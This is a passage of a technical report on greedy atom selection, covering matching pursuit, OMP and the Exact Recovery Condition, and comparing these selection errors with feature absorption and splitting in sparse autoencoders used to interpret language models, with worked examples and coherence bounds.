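# Greedy Atom-Selection Errors with Correlated Dictionary Directions, and How They Compare with Feature Absorption and Splitting in Sparse Autoencoders

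## What are atoms, matching pursuit and sparse autoencoders?

Matching pursuit is an algorithm that writes a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed collection. It works greedily, picking the direction that best matches the vector, subtracting that direction's contribution, and repeating on whatever remains. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that produces the same kind of sum but learns its collection of directions from data. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, train sparse autoencoders on the internal states of language models, hoping that each learned direction will stand for one recognisable concept.

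Both methods can fail when directions overlap. Matching pursuit can pick a direction that was not used to form the vector. Sparse autoencoders show feature splitting, where several narrow directions replace one general direction, and feature absorption, where a general direction goes unused on some inputs because a more specific direction represents the general feature instead. Which of these failures come from choosing badly among the right directions, and which come from having learned the wrong directions?

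### Atoms, dictionaries and the sparse approximation problem

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every word or word fragment. That list is an activation vector, x, with m entries. Work on sparse autoencoders usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis, on which x is approximately a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by how strongly some feature of the text is present:

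x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each direction dᵢ has length 1 and is called an atom. The n atoms form the dictionary D, and the atoms with nonzero coefficients zᵢ form the support of x. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa and colleagues, 2025) add the same three formal conditions to the hypothesis. The dictionary must be overcomplete, meaning that n is much larger than m. The inner product of any two different atoms must be small in absolute value. At most k coefficients can be nonzero on any one input, with k far below n.

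These conditions depend on one another. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so a model that represents more features than it has dimensions must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this causes interference, where a readout along one feature's direction also picks up every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. Sparsity keeps interference tolerable because few features are active at once.

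Overcompleteness also means that x no longer has a unique decomposition. Over a redundant dictionary every vector has infinitely many, and something has to single one out. The usual criterion is sparsity, which gives the sparse approximation problem:

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² over all z with at most k nonzero entries

Once the support is fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best coefficients. Finding the support is hard, because the obvious method is to try every set of k atoms. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, and an average input has 34 active features. There are more than 10¹⁰⁴ possible supports of that size.

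Sparse approximation is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries* (Çivril, 2017) notes that even approximating the best error within any factor is NP-hard when the dictionary is unrestricted. It also proves that the difficulty remains for some values of k when the overlap between atoms is capped at a fixed value, however small. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that finding the dictionary, by choosing atoms that represent a set of training vectors as sparsely as possible, is also NP-hard, even when there are only as many atoms as dimensions.

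These are worst-case results, and the problem can be much easier for particular dictionaries. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives this as the reason to study fast algorithms for restricted classes of dictionaries. The simplest such algorithms are greedy.

### Matching pursuit and its orthogonal version

Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced matching pursuit (MP) to signal processing in 1993 (IEEE, *Matching pursuit algorithms*). Statisticians already had the idea, which they called projection pursuit regression. *Matching Pursuit Before Computer Science*, by Jacques, identifies work by Friedman and Stuetzle as the forerunner that Mallat and Zhang cited. In *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (1994), Davis, Mallat and Zhang explain that finding an optimal answer is NP-hard and present MP as a fast alternative that doesn't guarantee one.

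MP tracks a residual r, which is x minus its current approximation. It starts with r₀ = x and all coefficients at zero. Step t goes as follows.

1. Compute the inner product ⟨rₜ₋₁, dᵢ⟩ for every atom.
2. Choose the atom for which |⟨rₜ₋₁, dᵢ⟩| is largest, and call it gₜ.
3. Set cₜ = ⟨rₜ₋₁, gₜ⟩ and add cₜ to that atom's coefficient.
4. Set rₜ = rₜ₋₁ − cₜgₜ.

The algorithm stops after a set number of steps or when the residual is small enough. On a dictionary of the benchmark's size, 34 steps take about 557,000 inner products.

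The selection rule has a simple justification. Subtracting a multiple c of an atom d from the residual r leaves a squared error of ‖r − cd‖². The best value of c is ⟨r, d⟩, and the error is then ‖r‖² − ⟨r, d⟩². So the atom with the largest absolute inner product is the one that reduces the error most in a single step. The new residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, and Pythagoras gives

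‖rₜ‖² = ‖rₜ₋₁‖² − cₜ²

The error therefore never rises, a property that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates from Mallat and Zhang's original paper. If the space is finite-dimensional and the atoms span it, the residual shrinks to zero exponentially fast. But the residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latest atom. A later subtraction can put back some of an earlier atom's direction, so MP may have to select that atom again.

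Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) repairs this. It selects atoms by the same rule, but after each selection it recomputes all the coefficients together. If Gₜ is the matrix whose columns are the atoms chosen so far, then OMP sets

a = (GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹Gₜᵀx  and  rₜ = x − Gₜa

The residual is now perpendicular to every chosen atom, so OMP never picks the same atom twice and reaches a zero residual after at most m steps. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) gives an example with two non-perpendicular atoms in a plane, where OMP finishes in two steps but MP only approaches the target, without reaching it in any finite number of steps. Refitting takes extra computation, and which method needs less overall depends on the signal. In the paper's tests with a dictionary of 351 wavelets, OMP needed three to eight times more computation than MP to reach a given error on one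 signal. On another signal, built from three atoms, MP needed about twenty times more than OMP.

The refit gives the best coefficients for the atoms that OMP has chosen, but those atoms may not be the best ones. Pati and colleagues explicitly exclude the problem of selecting an optimal subset from their notion of optimality, and OMP has no step that removes an atom once it is chosen.

When the atoms are perpendicular, MP and OMP both choose the best set of atoms. For example, suppose d₁, d₂ and d₃ are perpendicular atoms in three dimensions, x = 3d₁ + d₂ + 2d₃, and two atoms are allowed. The first inner products are 3, 1 and 2, so MP picks d₁ with coefficient 3. The residual is d₂ + 2d₃, with squared length 5. Its inner products with the atoms are 0, 1 and 2, so MP picks d₃ with coefficient 2 and leaves d₂, with squared length 1. OMP makes the same picks, and its refit returns the same coefficients.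 The other pairs leave larger squared errors, 4 for d₁ with d₂ and 9 for d₂ with d₃.

The result holds for any set of perpendicular atoms that spans the space. The smallest squared error for a support S is ‖x‖² minus the sum of ⟨x, dᵢ⟩² over S, so the best support consists of the k atoms with the largest absolute inner products with x. MP finds exactly these, because subtracting one atom leaves the scores of the others alone. In general, the score of atom dⱼ changes at each step according to

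⟨rₜ, dⱼ⟩ = ⟨rₜ₋₁, dⱼ⟩ − cₜ⟨gₜ, dⱼ⟩

and for perpendicular atoms the last term is zero. When atoms overlap, it isn't. Each choice then alters the scores on which the next choice depends, and even the first scores mix contributions from several atoms.

The standard measure of this overlap is coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms:

μ = max |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩| over i ≠ j

Coherence, μ, is 0 if all the atoms are perpendicular and 1 if two are identical or exactly opposite. It can't be 0 in an overcomplete dictionary, because n atoms in m dimensions have a coherence of at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, this lower bound is about 0.035. Real dictionaries tend to have much higher coherence. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, an atom's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15, even after a procedure that pushes the directions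 apart. Coherence is the maximum of these overlaps, so it is at least as high as their average. Tropp warns that coherence is a crude summary, because one pair of near-duplicates brings μ close to 1 even if every other pair is perpendicular.

### Sparse autoencoders

MP needs someone to supply the dictionary. For the activations of a language model nobody knows the right one, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns it. The network has an encoder, which turns x into a list of n coefficients, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an approximation of x:

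z = σ(E(x − b) + e)
x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices, e and b are bias vectors, and σ is a nonlinearity that sets most entries of z to zero. The commonest choices are ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and TopK, which keeps the k largest values and discards the rest. Training adjusts all of these parameters to minimise an average over many activation vectors of

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z) + αA

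where S(z) is a penalty on dense codes, often the sum of the absolute values of z, and A is an optional extra term that keeps units from falling permanently silent. TopK needs no penalty, since it fixes the number of active units directly. The count of nonzero entries in z is the L0.

Each entry of z belongs to one hidden unit, or latent. Shi and colleagues prefer this word to "feature" because it is an open question whether a given latent matches any feature the model itself uses. The researcher chooses the width n, and it is weak evidence of how many features the model has.

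The decoder is a dictionary in the sense used above. Apart from the constant b, the output x̂ is a weighted sum of the columns of D, which researchers normally keep at length 1. The active latents are the support of this sum. The main difference from MP's output is that ReLU latents, unlike MP's coefficients, cannot be negative.

The encoder does the job of MP's loop in one pass. If E is the transpose of D and the biases are zero, a TopK encoder computes the inner product of x with every atom and keeps the k largest. In the example with three perpendicular atoms, it would return 3 and 2, just as MP does. But it never subtracts the first atom's contribution, so it can keep a second atom whose inner product is large only because that atom resembles the first. Training can correct for some of this, because E need not stay equal to the transpose of D, and the biases can set thresholds that filter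 out weak interference.

The encoder can't correct for all of this. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the encoder's output with the best sparse code that an unrestricted algorithm could find, and call the shortfall the amortisation gap. ("Amortised" means that the network does the optimisation once, in training, instead of again for each input.) They prove that the gap is nonzero for any encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, when inputs may combine any two or more features and there are more features than dimensions. This holds even where exact recovery is possible in principle, because the linear map turns the m-dimensional input x into n scores that span at most m dimensions, and a simple nonlinearity can't turn all of those scores into the right sparse codes. The theorem covers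 every sparse combination of features, so an encoder may still do well on the narrower range of combinations found in real data.

Shi and colleagues report that the usual defence of keeping such a weak encoder is that the language model's own later layers may also be unable to use a code that only an iterative solver can extract. Nobody in that discussion had tested this argument. Costa and colleagues instead used matching pursuit itself as the encoder, in a design named MP-SAE.

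O'Neill and colleagues also separate two tasks that SAE training combines. Sparse inference finds the coefficients for a given dictionary, and dictionary learning finds the atoms. One can freeze a trained decoder, discard the encoder, and solve for the coefficients by a better method. If a fault disappears, the encoder caused it, but if it remains even with the best available solver, the dictionary is probably the cause. The tasks are harder to separate during training because the decoder learns from the encoder's codes, so selection errors repeated over millions of examples can produce bad atoms.

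### Two meanings of "correlated"

Writers on this subject use "correlated features" both for pairs of atoms with a large inner product and for pairs of features that tend to be active on the same inputs. In this report, "correlated directions" means the atoms, and "co-occurring features" means the features that tend to be active together.

Co-occurrence and overlapping directions can each exist without the other. For example, every input about a golden retriever is also about a dog, so the "golden retriever" feature never appears without the "dog" feature. Their directions can still be perpendicular if "golden retriever" represents only what distinguishes the breed from other dogs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build their benchmark in much this way. They draw the directions at random and impose the hierarchy separately, by controlling which features fire together.

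Two atoms can overlap even if their features never occur together. For example, suppose the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose inner product is 0.8, stand for "this passage is in Spanish" and "this passage is in Portuguese". If every passage is in a single language, no passage has both features.

In trained networks, features that occur together often have similar directions, which helps explain why people confuse the two properties. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to compress lists of which words appear in chunks of Wikipedia text. The direction for "Christmas" lined up with the direction for "December", so the presence of one word helped to reconstruct the other. But co-occurrence alone does not determine the geometry. In a smaller experiment, they used twelve features with a fixed circular pattern of co-occurrence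 and varied only the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU autoencoder arranged the directions in a circle that mirrored the data. With six to ten, it put features in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it made all the directions perpendicular.

The two properties also affect the algorithms at different points. MP selects atoms using only their inner products with the residual, so for a given x and D it selects the same atoms whether two features occur together on every input or on one in a million. An SAE's loss is averaged over the training data, so how often features occur together directly affects which atoms are worth learning.

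## When does matching pursuit choose a wrong first atom?

Take three atoms, e₁ = (1, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529), and let the input be x = e₁ + e₂. The inner product of x with both e₁ and e₂ is 1, and with c it is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. So matching pursuit (MP) picks c first, although c is not part of the input.

The three atoms are linearly independent, so e₁ + e₂ is the only way to write x with them, and ambiguity can't explain the mistake. Matching pursuit chose c because it is the best single atom for x. Picking c leaves a squared error of 2 − 1.2² = 0.56, whereas picking e₁ or e₂ leaves 1. But the best pair is e₁ and e₂, which leaves no error.

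If c is instead (a, a, √(1 − 2a²)), it overlaps e₁ and e₂ by a each. Its score is the sum of these overlaps, 2a, while e₁ and e₂ each score 1, so matching pursuit chooses c first when a exceeds 1/2. If x is the sum of k perpendicular atoms, another atom that overlaps each of them by a scores ka, and matching pursuit chooses it first when a exceeds 1/k. With 34 atoms, the average number active in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, an overlap of 0.03 with each is enough.

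Whether MP makes this error also depends on the coefficients. For x = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ with b₁ ≥ b₂ > 0, the original c scores 0.6(b₁ + b₂) and e₁ scores b₁, so MP picks c only if b₁ < 1.5b₂. On 2e₁ + e₂, the scores of e₁, e₂ and c are 2, 1 and 1.8, and MP correctly starts with e₁. On e₁ − e₂, the two contributions to c's score cancel. If b₁ and b₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, MP picks c on about one input in eight. A guarantee that covers every choice of coefficients will therefore require much stricter conditions than one that covers most of them.

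### The Exact Recovery Condition

Tropp gives a guarantee of the strict kind. Suppose x is a combination of k linearly independent atoms with support S. Call these the true atoms and all the others wrong atoms, and let D_S be the matrix whose columns are the true atoms. For a residual r, the greedy ratio is

ρ(r) = (largest |⟨r, d⟩| over wrong atoms d) / (largest |⟨r, dᵢ⟩| over true atoms dᵢ)

MP and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) pick a true atom exactly when this ratio is below 1. Tropp counts a tie as a failure, since the algorithm has no rule for settling it correctly.

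The next step is to write the wrong atoms' scores in terms of the true atoms' scores. As long as every pick so far has been right, r is a combination of true atoms, because x is one and so is everything the algorithm has subtracted from it. Projecting r onto the span of the true atoms therefore leaves it unchanged. The projection matrix is D_S D_S⁺, where D_S⁺ = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of D_S. This matrix is symmetric, so it equals its own transpose, and

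r = (D_S⁺)ᵀ D_Sᵀ r

Taking the inner product of both sides with a wrong atom d gives

⟨r, d⟩ = w₁u₁ + … + wₖuₖ,  where w = D_S⁺d and u = D_Sᵀr

The entries of u are the true atoms' scores. The entries of w are the coefficients with which the true atoms best approximate d, in the least-squares sense. So a wrong atom's score is a weighted sum of the true atoms' scores, and its absolute value is at most the largest |uᵢ| times |w₁| + … + |wₖ|. Dividing by the largest |uᵢ| gives

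ρ(r) ≤ max over wrong atoms d of ‖D_S⁺d‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute entries. The Exact Recovery Condition (ERC) requires the right-hand side to be below 1.

If the ERC holds, the first pick is right. The residual is still a combination of true atoms, so the second pick is right too, and so on. OMP never repeats an atom, so it has found all k true atoms after k steps. Tropp credits Gribonval and Nielsen with observing that the proof also covers plain MP, which picks only true atoms but may pick some of them more than once.

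In the example, D_S has columns e₁ and e₂, so w = (0.6, 0.6) and the ERC quantity is 1.2. For the general version of c, the quantity is 2a, which is below 1 exactly when a is below 1/2. This agrees with the direct calculation.

### When the condition fails

Tropp also proves a converse. If every combination of k atoms has only one k-atom representation, and the ERC fails for some support, then OMP fails on some input with that support. The proof constructs the input. Take a wrong atom d for which the entries of w have an absolute sum of at least 1, and choose u so that each entry is 1 or −1, with the same sign as the matching entry of w. Since the true atoms are linearly independent, some combination of them has exactly these scores:

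x = D_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹u

On this input, every true atom scores 1 in absolute value, while d scores |w₁| + … + |wₖ|, which is at least 1. OMP therefore picks a wrong atom at its first step. By uniqueness, no k-atom representation of x contains d, so OMP can't finish in k steps. With the three example atoms, w = (0.6, 0.6) gives u = (1, 1), and the construction returns e₁ + e₂.

The ERC has to be checked separately for each support. Suppose e₁ and c are the true atoms and e₂ is the wrong one. Then w = (−0.5625, 0.9375), whose absolute values sum to 1.5, and the construction gives a multiple of c − e₁. For the signal c − e₁, the scores of e₁, c and e₂ are −0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so MP picks e₂.

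That input needs a negative coefficient, which a ReLU latent can't have. The encoder in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* likewise picks the largest inner product without taking absolute values. If e₁ and c both have positive coefficients, e₂ is never picked first, because c always has a larger inner product with the input. So the ERC can be stricter than necessary for non-negative codes. In the opening example, though, no coefficient or overlap is negative, so MP-SAE would pick c just as MP does.

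For OMP, the first step also has the weakest guarantee. Once OMP has picked some true atoms, the residual is perpendicular to them, so their entries in u are zero and only the remaining atoms' weights count. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011) use this in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* to derive conditions for the later steps. If OMP starts correctly with e₁ in the three-atom example, the relevant sum falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the second pick is guaranteed to be correct.

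### Bounds from coherence

Checking the ERC requires knowing the true support, which is what the algorithm is meant to find. Tropp therefore derives a stricter condition that depends only on the dictionary and k. This condition uses the cumulative coherence μ₁(k), the largest total absolute overlap between one atom and any k others. μ₁(1) is the ordinary coherence μ, and μ₁(k) is at most kμ.

The vector in the ERC is (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ times D_Sᵀd. The entries of D_Sᵀd are the overlaps between d and the k true atoms, so their absolute sum is at most μ₁(k). The matrix D_SᵀD_S is the identity plus the overlaps among the true atoms, and each column of those overlaps has an absolute sum of at most μ₁(k − 1). If μ₁(k − 1) is below 1, expanding the inverse as a geometric series shows that it can enlarge an absolute sum by a factor of at most 1/(1 − μ₁(k − 1)). Hence

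‖D_S⁺d‖₁ ≤ μ₁(k) / (1 − μ₁(k − 1))

and the ERC holds for every support of size k if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. Replacing μ₁(k) with kμ gives the better-known version:

k < (1/μ + 1)/2,  or equivalently  μ < 1/(2k − 1)

For two atoms, this bound requires a coherence below 1/3, but in the opening example c needed an overlap above 1/2 to be chosen. The thresholds differ because the true atoms in that example are perpendicular. Suppose instead that they overlap by −μ with each other and by +μ with a wrong atom. On their sum, each true atom then scores 1 − μ and the wrong atom scores 2μ, so they tie at μ = 1/3. With k true atoms arranged this way, the scores are 1 − (k − 1)μ and kμ, which are equal at μ = 1/(2k − 1). The bound is therefore the best that coherence alone can give. Herzet, Soussen and colleagues (2012), in *Coherence-based Partial Exact Recovery Condition for OMP/OLS*, credit this result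 to Cai and Wang.

Cumulative coherence gives a much better guarantee when each atom overlaps strongly with only a few others. Tropp gives the example of an infinite sequence of atoms in which atoms i and j overlap by 0.2 to the power |i − j|. The coherence is 0.2, which guarantees only that OMP recovers combinations of up to two atoms. But each atom's overlaps with all the others add up to no more than 0.5, and from this Tropp shows that OMP recovers every finite combination.

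These guarantees are very weak for dictionaries like those of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), where tens of latents are usually active on an input. They cover up to 3 atoms at a coherence of 0.15, which is about the lowest the benchmark's dictionary can have, and only 1 atom at a coherence of 0.71. Covering the benchmark's 34 atoms would require a coherence below 1/67, or about 0.015, but the minimum for a dictionary of that size is 0.035. Even at that minimum, the guarantees would cover only 14 atoms.

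The cumulative version of the condition doesn't provide a guarantee here either. It requires two sums of an atom's largest overlaps to total less than 1. If the directions are random, an atom has many neighbours at nearly the same distance, and its 34 largest overlaps add up to roughly 4.

The ERC itself can also fail by a wide margin when atoms share a common component. Soussen and colleagues built dictionaries of 1,000 atoms in 100 dimensions by adding a random multiple of one constant vector to each random atom. For supports of ten atoms, the average ERC quantity was 7 when the multiples ranged up to 10, 54 when they ranged up to 100, and 322 when they ranged up to 1,000.

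A bound for the whole dictionary may still be too pessimistic for the supports that occur in practice. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* measured cumulative coherence in autoencoders with 1,000 atoms, trained on images of handwritten digits and using ten atoms per image. The MP-SAE dictionary was more coherent than those of the standard designs, but the atoms it used together on one image were less coherent than theirs. This isn't evidence that it picked the right atoms, because subtracting each chosen atom steers MP away from similar ones whether or not the first choice was correct. The ERC also depends on overlaps between true and wrong atoms, not just on those among the atoms in use.

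### Other algorithms on the same input

Orthogonal least squares (OLS) is a slower greedy method. At each step it tries every remaining atom, refitting all the coefficients for each, and keeps the one that gives the smallest error. The first step fits only one coefficient, so the smallest error comes from the atom with the largest absolute inner product, which MP and OMP also choose. All three algorithms therefore pick c first. Soussen and colleagues prove that the ERC is the exact worst-case condition for OLS as well.

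OMP and OLS can differ from the second step on. Soussen and colleagues describe a family of four-atom dictionaries in which OMP never recovers a certain pair of atoms, whatever their coefficients. In one of these dictionaries, the true atoms are (0.985, 0.174, 0) and (0.985, −0.174, 0), which overlap by 0.94, and the wrong atoms are (0, 0.707, 0.707) and (0, 0.707, −0.707). If OMP picks a true atom first, the residual contains only the small part of the other true atom that is perpendicular to the first. Per unit of residual length, the missing true atom scores 0.34 and each wrong atom scores 0.70, so OMP picks a wrong one. OLS in effect divides each atom's score by the length of its part perpendicular to the atoms already chosen. This raises the missing true atom's score to 1 and leaves the wrong atoms near 0.70, so OLS picks the true atom.

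A TopK encoder whose encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder, with zero biases, also ranks c first. It chooses the k atoms with the largest inner products, which signal processing researchers call thresholding. *Average performance of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP) for sparse approximation* (Schnass, 2018) shows that thresholding is guaranteed to select the correct atoms if 2kμ, where μ is the coherence, is smaller than the ratio of the smallest true coefficient to the largest. At a coherence of 0.15, the guarantee covers up to three atoms if their coefficients are equal but only one if the ratio is 1/2. Unequal coefficients make recovery harder because thresholding, unlike MP, never subtracts the strong atoms' contributions.

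Basis pursuit doesn't select atoms one at a time. Among all the coefficient vectors that reproduce x exactly, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With only e₁, e₂ and c in the dictionary, e₁ + e₂ is the only exact representation, so basis pursuit must return it. This remains true if the dictionary also contains e₃ = (0, 0, 1). Using an amount t of c then saves 0.6t on each of e₁ and e₂, but it also brings in an unwanted third coordinate, which takes 0.529t of e₃ to cancel. The total changes from 2 to

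2 + t − 1.2t + 0.529t = 2 + 0.329t

so any positive amount of c makes the total worse. The ERC quantity of 1.2 reflects only the part of c that lies in the span of e₁ and e₂, and the greedy rule likewise ignores the part outside it. Basis pursuit has to pay for that part.

Tropp proves that the ERC is also sufficient for basis pursuit. Multiplying any other exact representation by D_S⁺ gives back the true coefficients. Under the ERC, this multiplication can't increase the sum of absolute values, and it strictly reduces the part contributed by wrong atoms, so the true coefficients have the smallest sum. But the ERC isn't necessary, and the outcome depends on the other atoms in the dictionary. If the dictionary contains c′ = (0.6, 0.6, −0.529) instead of e₃, then x is also 0.83c + 0.83c′, whose coefficients add up to only 1.67, and basis pursuit returns c and c′. In that case x has two two-atom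 representations, and x alone doesn't determine which one produced it.

### Typical inputs

On typical inputs, greedy methods do far better than these guarantees suggest. Tropp, in *Average-Case Analysis of Greedy Pursuit*, describes an experiment with 256 atoms in 128 dimensions, half of them single-coordinate spikes and half Fourier waves. The coherence is about 0.088, so the worst-case bound guarantees recovery for up to 6 atoms. When the nonzero coefficients were drawn from a normal distribution, OMP reliably recovered the whole support for up to 64 atoms, in tests of 1,000 signals at each sparsity level. Tropp could not explain this rigorously, mainly because each residual depends on the earlier picks and therefore on the input, which rules out the usual probability arguments.

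Schnass later proved that OMP recovers the support with high probability when the coefficients have random signs and shrink geometrically, each at most α times the one before, with α below 1. The theorem requires k to be below some constant times (1 − α)/(μ² log n). This limit grows with 1/μ², whereas the worst-case limit grows with 1/μ. The proof needs the coefficients to shrink because with k equal coefficients OMP could pass through any of 2ᵏ partial supports, too many for the proof to cover. When the coefficients shrink, OMP is very unlikely to pick an atom with a small coefficient before one with a much larger coefficient, so far fewer partial supports matter.

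The theorem explains the trend but gives no guarantee for any particular SAE. For a dictionary of 16,384 atoms with a coherence of 0.15, the theorem's condition, with its explicit constants, fails even when only one atom is active, a case the worst-case bound easily covers.

A rough calculation shows why typical inputs are easier. Suppose that all 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions are random and that 34 of them are active with coefficient 1. The overlap between two directions then has a standard deviation of about 0.036. A wrong atom's score is the sum of 34 overlaps, with a standard deviation of about 0.21, and the largest of the 16,350 wrong scores is about 0.87. A true atom's score is 1 plus its overlaps with the other 33, and the best of the 34 reaches about 1.4, so MP's first pick is almost always right. Yet the ERC quantity for such a support is around 1.5, which means that some input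 built from the same 34 atoms would make the first pick wrong. The signs and sizes of that input's coefficients must line up with one particular wrong atom, and this rarely happens by chance.

Both the theorem and the calculation rely on contributions partly cancelling, which may not happen in a trained SAE. Latents are normally positive, and features that occur together can acquire similar directions, as in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues. If an atom overlaps positively with several features that are often active together, their contributions to its score repeatedly add up, as they did for c. More generally, Soussen and colleagues point out that probabilistic guarantees depend on how well the assumed random model matches real data.

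### Unequal coefficients

A weaker assumption than random signs is that some coefficients are much larger than others. Let M be the largest true coefficient in absolute value and T the sum of all the absolute values. The atom with the largest coefficient scores at least M − μ(T − M), because the other true atoms can take away at most μ(T − M). A wrong atom scores at most μT. So the first pick is right whenever

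M/T > 2μ/(1 + μ)

Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen (2014) derive an equivalent condition in *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay*. The hardest case for this kind of guarantee is when all k coefficients are equal. M/T is then 1/k, and the condition reduces to μ < 1/(2k − 1).

The condition does not depend on k, the number of active atoms. At a coherence of 0.15, the first pick is certain to be right if the largest coefficient makes up more than 26% of the total.

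Recovering the whole support requires stronger conditions than choosing a correct first atom. Herzet and colleagues prove that OMP and OLS recover it if μ is below 1/k and each coefficient is more than twice the next. No assumption about the coefficients can relax the 1/k limit, because there is a dictionary with μ = 1/k for which both algorithms pick a wrong atom within k steps, whatever the coefficients are. Steep decay in the coefficients can therefore at most roughly double the number of atoms that coherence alone guarantees will be recovered.

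| Coherence | Atoms guaranteed, any coefficients | Atoms guaranteed, each coefficient more than twice the next | Share of the total that makes the first pick safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 (minimum for 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions) | 14 | 28 | 7% |
| 0.15 | 3 | 6 | 26% |
| 0.60 (opening example) | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 83% |

Coefficient decay does not help basis pursuit, because its success depends on the signs of the true coefficients, not their sizes. Schnass concludes that neither method is better overall, since OMP has the advantage when coefficients decay quickly and basis pursuit has it when they are about equal.

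### Noise

So far x has been an exact sum of k atoms. Tropp points out that if k is smaller than the dimension, such vectors fill none of the volume of the space. An activation vector will always have a remainder that the k atoms don't capture, and this remainder acts as noise in the scores.

When two atoms have close scores, a small amount of noise can change which one matching pursuit chooses first. Suppose c overlaps e₁ and e₂ by 0.45 each, which makes its third coordinate 0.771. On the input e₁ + e₂, c scores 0.9, while e₁ and e₂ each score 1. Adding noise of 0.15 in the third coordinate raises c's score to 1.02, so matching pursuit chooses c. If the coefficients were 10 instead of 1, the same noise would not change the choice.

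In the worst arrangement for coherence μ, with k equal coefficients of size v, the true atoms' scores exceed the wrong atoms' scores by v(1 − (2k − 1)μ). Noise of length ε can lower a true atom's score and raise a wrong atom's score by up to ε each, so the first pick is safe if v is larger than 2ε/(1 − (2k − 1)μ). Herzet and colleagues cite a result by Donoho and others that guarantees recovery of the whole support when every true coefficient exceeds this threshold.

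Random noise does less harm than arbitrary noise can, because it is nearly perpendicular to most atoms. Tropp works out a case with 4,096 atoms in 1,024 dimensions, a coherence of 1/32 and ten active atoms. OMP finds the support with 99% probability when the random noise has about twenty times the power that the guarantee for arbitrary noise allows.

Amiraz, Krauthgamer and Nadler (2020), in *Tight Recovery Guarantees for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Under Gaussian Noise*, determine fairly precisely how large the coefficients must be. Let the noise in each coordinate be normal with standard deviation σ, and write k as n to the power β. For large n, OMP recovers the support with high probability if μ is below 1/(2k − 1) and the smallest true coefficient is at least

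σ(1 + √β)√(2 log n) / (1 − (2k − 1)μ)

The factor √(2 log n) appears because any wrong atom can match the noise by chance, and the best match among n atoms scores about σ√(2 log n). The denominator accounts for how much correlation between atoms reduces the true atoms' lead over wrong ones. With 16,384 atoms, three of them active, and a coherence of 0.15, the smallest coefficient must be about 24 times σ, compared with about 6 times σ without the denominator.

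Amiraz and colleagues also prove that the threshold can't be much lower. In the same worst arrangement, with equal coefficients somewhat below the threshold, OMP almost certainly picks a wrong atom at its first step. In their simulations with three active atoms out of 8,192, OMP also failed on random atoms and on a combination of two perpendicular bases when the coefficients were that small.

The formula uses the smallest coefficient because OMP has to find every atom, and the weakest may be the only one left at the last step. For the first pick, a largest coefficient above the threshold is sufficient. A weak feature therefore doesn't put the first pick at risk when a strong one is also active, though OMP may miss the weak feature later. The first pick is at risk when all the active features are weak.

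## Why does one component end up spread over several atoms?

In the three-atom example, matching pursuit (MP) first gives c a coefficient of 1.2, although the input is e₁ + e₂. Subtracting 1.2c leaves the residual (0.28, 0.28, −0.635). The first two entries are the parts of e₁ and e₂ that c doesn't cover. The third is an error that c introduced, since the input is zero in that coordinate. Later steps have to fill in the first two coordinates and cancel the third, one atom at a time.

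| Step | Atom | Change | c | e₁ | e₂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | +1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 2 | e₁ | +0.28 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | e₂ | +0.28 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 4 | c | −0.336 | 0.864 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 5 | e₁ | +0.202 | 0.864 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 6 | e₂ | +0.202 | 0.864 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 7 | c | −0.242 | 0.622 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

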